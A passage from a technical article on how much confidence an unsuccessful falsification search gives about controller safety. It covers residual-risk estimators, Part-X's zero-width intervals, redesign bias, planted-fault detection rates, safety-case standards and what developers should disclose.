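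If the search restarts from independent random points, the formula applies again, but each restart counts as one test. Ten restarts of 150 simulations each give n = 10, not 1,500. The bound is then 26%, and it applies to the share of starting points from which the search would reach a violation. An engineer who wants a bound on the share of inputs that cause a violation can run a separate set of random tests. Some optimisers begin with a batch of random inputs, and these can count as such tests. If 100 of them produce no violations, the bound is 3%.

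Lee and Böhme (2025) study the same problem for software fuzzers in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. They define residual risk as the probability that the next test reveals a bug, after a campaign that has found none. They bound it by the probability that the next test reaches something new, such as code that no earlier test ran, and estimate that probability as the fraction of tests that ran at least one piece of code no other test ran. In their example, 3 of the first 100 tests did so, which gives an estimate of 3%.

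The older Good–Turing estimator counts the pieces of code instead of the tests. In the same example, one test enters a long, rarely used part of the program, which raises the count from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. On real programs, the median error of Lee and Böhme's estimator was a fifth of the older one's.

Both estimators assume independent tests from a fixed distribution. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this assumption fails for search-based testing, because earlier results steer later tests. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this effect adaptive bias. The chance of finding a given error rises during the campaign, so an estimate based on early tests can be too low. The paper proposes two classes of estimators that allow for this bias. *STADS* (2018) reports that the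 bias matters most at the start of a campaign and shrinks as new discoveries become rarer.

These estimators would need changes before they could work for a controller. A program often runs unusual code just before it crashes, but a simulated car that reaches 121 may run exactly the same code as one that reaches 119. Code coverage could therefore level off long before the search came near a violation.

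### Part-X and its bounds of zero

Part-X, the method of Pedrielli and colleagues, tries to combine an optimiser's efficiency with a statistical statement. It estimates what share of the search space violates the requirement, and where:

1. It treats the whole search space as one region and simulates some inputs spread across it. It then adds inputs that Bayesian optimisation selects because their robustness may be low.
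2. It fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the robustness Ŷ(x) at every untested input x and gives a standard error s(x), which is zero at tested inputs and grows with distance from them.
3. It computes Ŷ(x) − 1.96s(x) and Ŷ(x) + 1.96s(x) at many random points. If even the lowest value of Ŷ − 1.96s is above zero, it classes the region as safe. If even the highest value of Ŷ + 1.96s is below zero, it classes the region as violating.
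4. Otherwise it splits the region in two and repeats the process, with a separate model for each half.
5. It goes on testing the regions it has classed, and reopens them if new results contradict the verdict.

This resembles branch and bound but uses statistical predictions instead of guaranteed bounds. The separate models help when robustness jumps, because one smooth model for the whole space would fit the jumps badly.

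Part-X can be accurate. For the F-16 starting at 2,300 feet, it estimated that 0.0687% of the initial angles lead to a crash, and random sampling gave 0.0679%. Part-X used up to 5,000 simulations per run, while each random estimate used 250,000. Its accuracy is less clear on a standard test function with three separate violating regions. Fifty runs of Part-X put the violating share at 17.65%, with almost no variation between runs, while 150,000 random samples gave 17.03%. The gap is about six times the error expected from the random sampling, so at least one of the methods has a systematic error, which cannot be detected from the agreement among Part-X's runs.

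In the 2025 competition, Part-X was the only tool to report such estimates. On CC4, the requirement that the last two of five cars keep spreading out, it found no violation in ten runs of up to 2,000 simulations, and its 95% confidence interval for the violating share was zero to zero. FReaK found a violation of CC4 in all ten of its runs, and did so under the prescribed-input rule as well, so a difference in input shapes can't explain the discrepancy. Khandait and colleagues print the intervals but don't analyse them in depth.

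Rounding might explain the bounds reported as zero. The two smallest non-zero bounds in the results are 2.70 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.60 × 10⁻⁵. Both end in a zero, as they would if they had been rounded to six decimal places. Such rounding would also turn any bound below 5 × 10⁻⁷ into zero.

The violating share of CC4 could well be that small. With prescribed inputs, the throttle and brake each take 20 values during a run, so the search space has 40 dimensions. A violating region that covered two thirds of the range in every dimension would fill only (2/3)⁴⁰ of the space, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸. So for CC4 alone, a true share close to zero is compatible with the violations FReaK found, although printing it as "zero" would still be misleading.

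Rounding cannot explain every interval of zero to zero, because Part-X also gave that interval for two requirements whose shares of violations are too large to round to zero. With prescribed inputs, Part-X found a violation of the second-gear requirement in every run, and random search shows that about 1.3% of those inputs violate it. Part-X also found violations of CCx, the requirement that all five cars keep their distance, in all ten runs with prescribed inputs, and the random-search results suggest a share of about 0.07%.

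One likely cause is the way Part-X computes its intervals. The F-16 intervals of Pedrielli and colleagues match the average of the runs' estimates plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation. Such an interval measures how much the estimates vary between runs. If the competition's intervals were calculated the same way, ten runs that all estimated zero would produce an interval of zero to zero, whether or not the estimates were correct.

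Each run's estimate also depends on the Gaussian process. In 40 dimensions, almost every untested input is far from every tested one, so the model's prediction there is close to the average of the results so far. Suppose the robustness averages 3 in the tests, with a standard deviation of 1. The lower limit is then about 3 − 1.96 = 1.04 nearly everywhere, and Part-X classes the region as safe, even though an unusual combination of inputs could still have negative robustness. The limit also applies to one point at a time, so Part-X could class a whole region as safe even if the model gave every point in it a 2% chance of being a violation.

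Plateaus reduce the model's uncertainty even further. If every test in a region has the same robustness, the estimated variance is zero, and the model predicts that robustness everywhere in the region with no uncertainty. Gear requirements often have plateaus, but the published results don't show whether a plateau caused the zero for second gear.

Pedrielli and colleagues do prove error bounds, under five assumptions. Two of them are demanding in practice: that the model's parameters are known, when Part-X has to estimate them, and that the initial model passes a check against its own data. The proofs start from a general result about random samples. With probability at least 1 − α, the misclassified share of a region is at most

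(ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where n is the number of tests in the region and P is a probability that the model supplies. In the best case, P = 1. With α = 0.05 and 40 tests, the bound is 28%. With all 2,000 of a competition run's simulations in one region, it is about 1%. The theory therefore can't justify a bound of zero, and 2,000 plain random tests without a violation would give a much better bound, 0.15%.

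### Repairing a design against the optimiser

Engineers usually repair the design and search again whenever the optimiser finds a violation, stopping when it finds none. That final result is weaker evidence of safety than the same result on a design nobody had tuned, because the remaining violations tend to be ones the optimiser misses. This also happens when training neural Lyapunov functions. Zhou and colleagues deliberately used a similar loop to hide violations in neural networks from gradient attacks.

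Dawson and Fan measured the effect on a standard model of a 14-node power grid. An operator sets the output and voltage of each generator, and an adversary weakens transmission lines to push the grid beyond its limits. The adversary maintains ten combinations of line failures, called contingencies, and favours those that are both severe and likely. The two sides take turns improving their choices by local optimisation until neither makes progress.

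At the end, none of the ten predicted contingencies caused a failure, and the grid performed equally well under all of them. Dawson and Fan then drew a million contingencies at random, and 17.7% of them broke a voltage or power limit. At that rate, a random sample of ten would include at least one violation about 86% of the time. The adversary's ten were less informative because the operator had adapted to them.

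This problem concerns the steady state of a grid after lines fail, with no trajectory over time, so the 17.7% figure does not indicate how often a repaired vehicle controller would fail. But the mechanism requires only a local search and a design that adapts to it, and both are common in work on controllers.

Dawson and Fan's remedy replaces local optimisation with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves semi-randomly among contingencies and spends most of its time on severe and likely ones. This produces a more varied set. The resulting plan cost more to run on average, but none of the random contingencies was worse than the predicted ones.

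A simpler safeguard is to run a fresh set of random tests after the last repair. It loses its value if the engineer keeps redesigning until one set shows no violations. Suppose that every redesign still violates the safety requirement in 0.2% of cases. Each set of 1,500 tests then has a 5% chance of showing no violations, and over 14 redesigns there is a 51% chance that at least one set will show none. The report should therefore give the number of designs that failed before one passed.

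### When finding nothing is good evidence

An unsuccessful search does raise confidence if the search would probably have found a violation. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the system has a violation, and d the probability that the search finds one if it exists. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a violation is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

If q is 50% and d is 90%, this is 9%. If d is 20%, it is 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. So the value of an unsuccessful search depends mostly on d, which the search doesn't measure.

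Engineers can estimate the detection rate d by planting faults. They might delay a sensor, weaken the brakes or shift a controller threshold, confirm by replay that each change causes a violation, and then run the falsifier with the same settings as in the real test. If it finds all 20 planted faults, the earlier formula, applied in reverse, gives a detection rate of at least 0.05^(1/20), or 86%, with 95% confidence. To support a rate of 99% at the same confidence, the falsifier would have to find 299 planted faults without a miss.

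The planted faults must also resemble the unknown ones. A fault that makes a third of all inputs unsafe is easy to find, so finding it shows little about the search. Someone who doesn't know how the falsifier works should choose faults that range from obvious to barely noticeable.

The F-16 results show what such a range looks like. A lower starting altitude makes a crash easier to cause, so each altitude acts as a fault of known severity. Pedrielli and colleagues ran each method 50 times:

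| Starting altitude, feet | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random runs that found a crash | Lowest altitude Part-X reached, feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | −38.5 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | −0.4 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | −0.2 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 |

If an engineer ran Part-X once at 2,350 feet and found no crash, these figures would make a violation as severe as the one at 2,300 feet very unlikely. They would not rule out a violation as slight as the one at 2,338.4 feet, which Part-X missed in 46 of 50 runs.

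In the last column, each extra foot of starting altitude raises the lowest point by about one foot. The result at 2,350 feet fits that pattern, so the searches probably kept finding the same worst manoeuvre, which misses the ground there by more than 11 feet. A separate and much rarer kind of crash could still exist elsewhere among the initial angles, and the pattern wouldn't reveal it.

### Safety cases, standards and disclosure

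In regulated industries, developers often present this sort of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They break the main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. For an automated vehicle, the smaller claims might include that the formal requirement captures the danger, that the simulator is accurate, that the tested inputs cover what happens on the road, and that the search would have found a violation. An unsuccessful search supports only the last claim, and only if the developer can show how good the search is at finding violations.

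UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, is built around a safety case rather than a fixed set of tests. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as a camera misreading a scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A falsifier that finds a violation turns an unknown hazard into a known one, which the developer can remove. When it finds nothing, the developer still has to argue that the remaining unknown hazards pose an acceptable risk. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems require manufacturers to show that any simulation they rely on is credible, which addresses whether results from the model hold on the road.

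An outside assessor can judge an unsuccessful search only if the developer describes it fully. What teams submit to the falsification competition is enough to check a reported violation. To weigh a search that found none, an assessor needs more:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version of the system and simulator | A later change can introduce a violation |
| Exact requirement, initial states, input ranges and shapes, and horizon | The search says nothing about anything outside them |
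| Falsifier, solver, settings and random seeds | Others can repeat the search |
| Number of independent starts, and how the search chose them | Only independent starts count towards a statistical bound |
| Simulations allowed and simulations used | A search may have stopped early |
| Exit status of every run | "Locally optimal", "infeasible" and "out of iterations" call for different follow-up |
| Lowest robustness found, and the input that produced it | A near miss deserves a closer look |
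| Planted faults found and missed | They show what the search can detect |
| Violations found and repaired earlier | The design may have adapted to the optimiser |

For the simulated car, a suitable statement might read, with invented figures: "In 40 independent runs, each using its full budget of 1,500 simulations, the falsifier found no input that took the car above 120 in the first 20 seconds. The highest speed was 117.3. The throttle and brake could change every five seconds. With the same settings, the falsifier found 18 of 20 planted faults, and the two it missed needed a brake pulse shorter than five seconds. We made no repairs during the test. A separate set of 3,000 uniformly random inputs also produced no violation, so with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of such inputs violate the requirement in this simulator."
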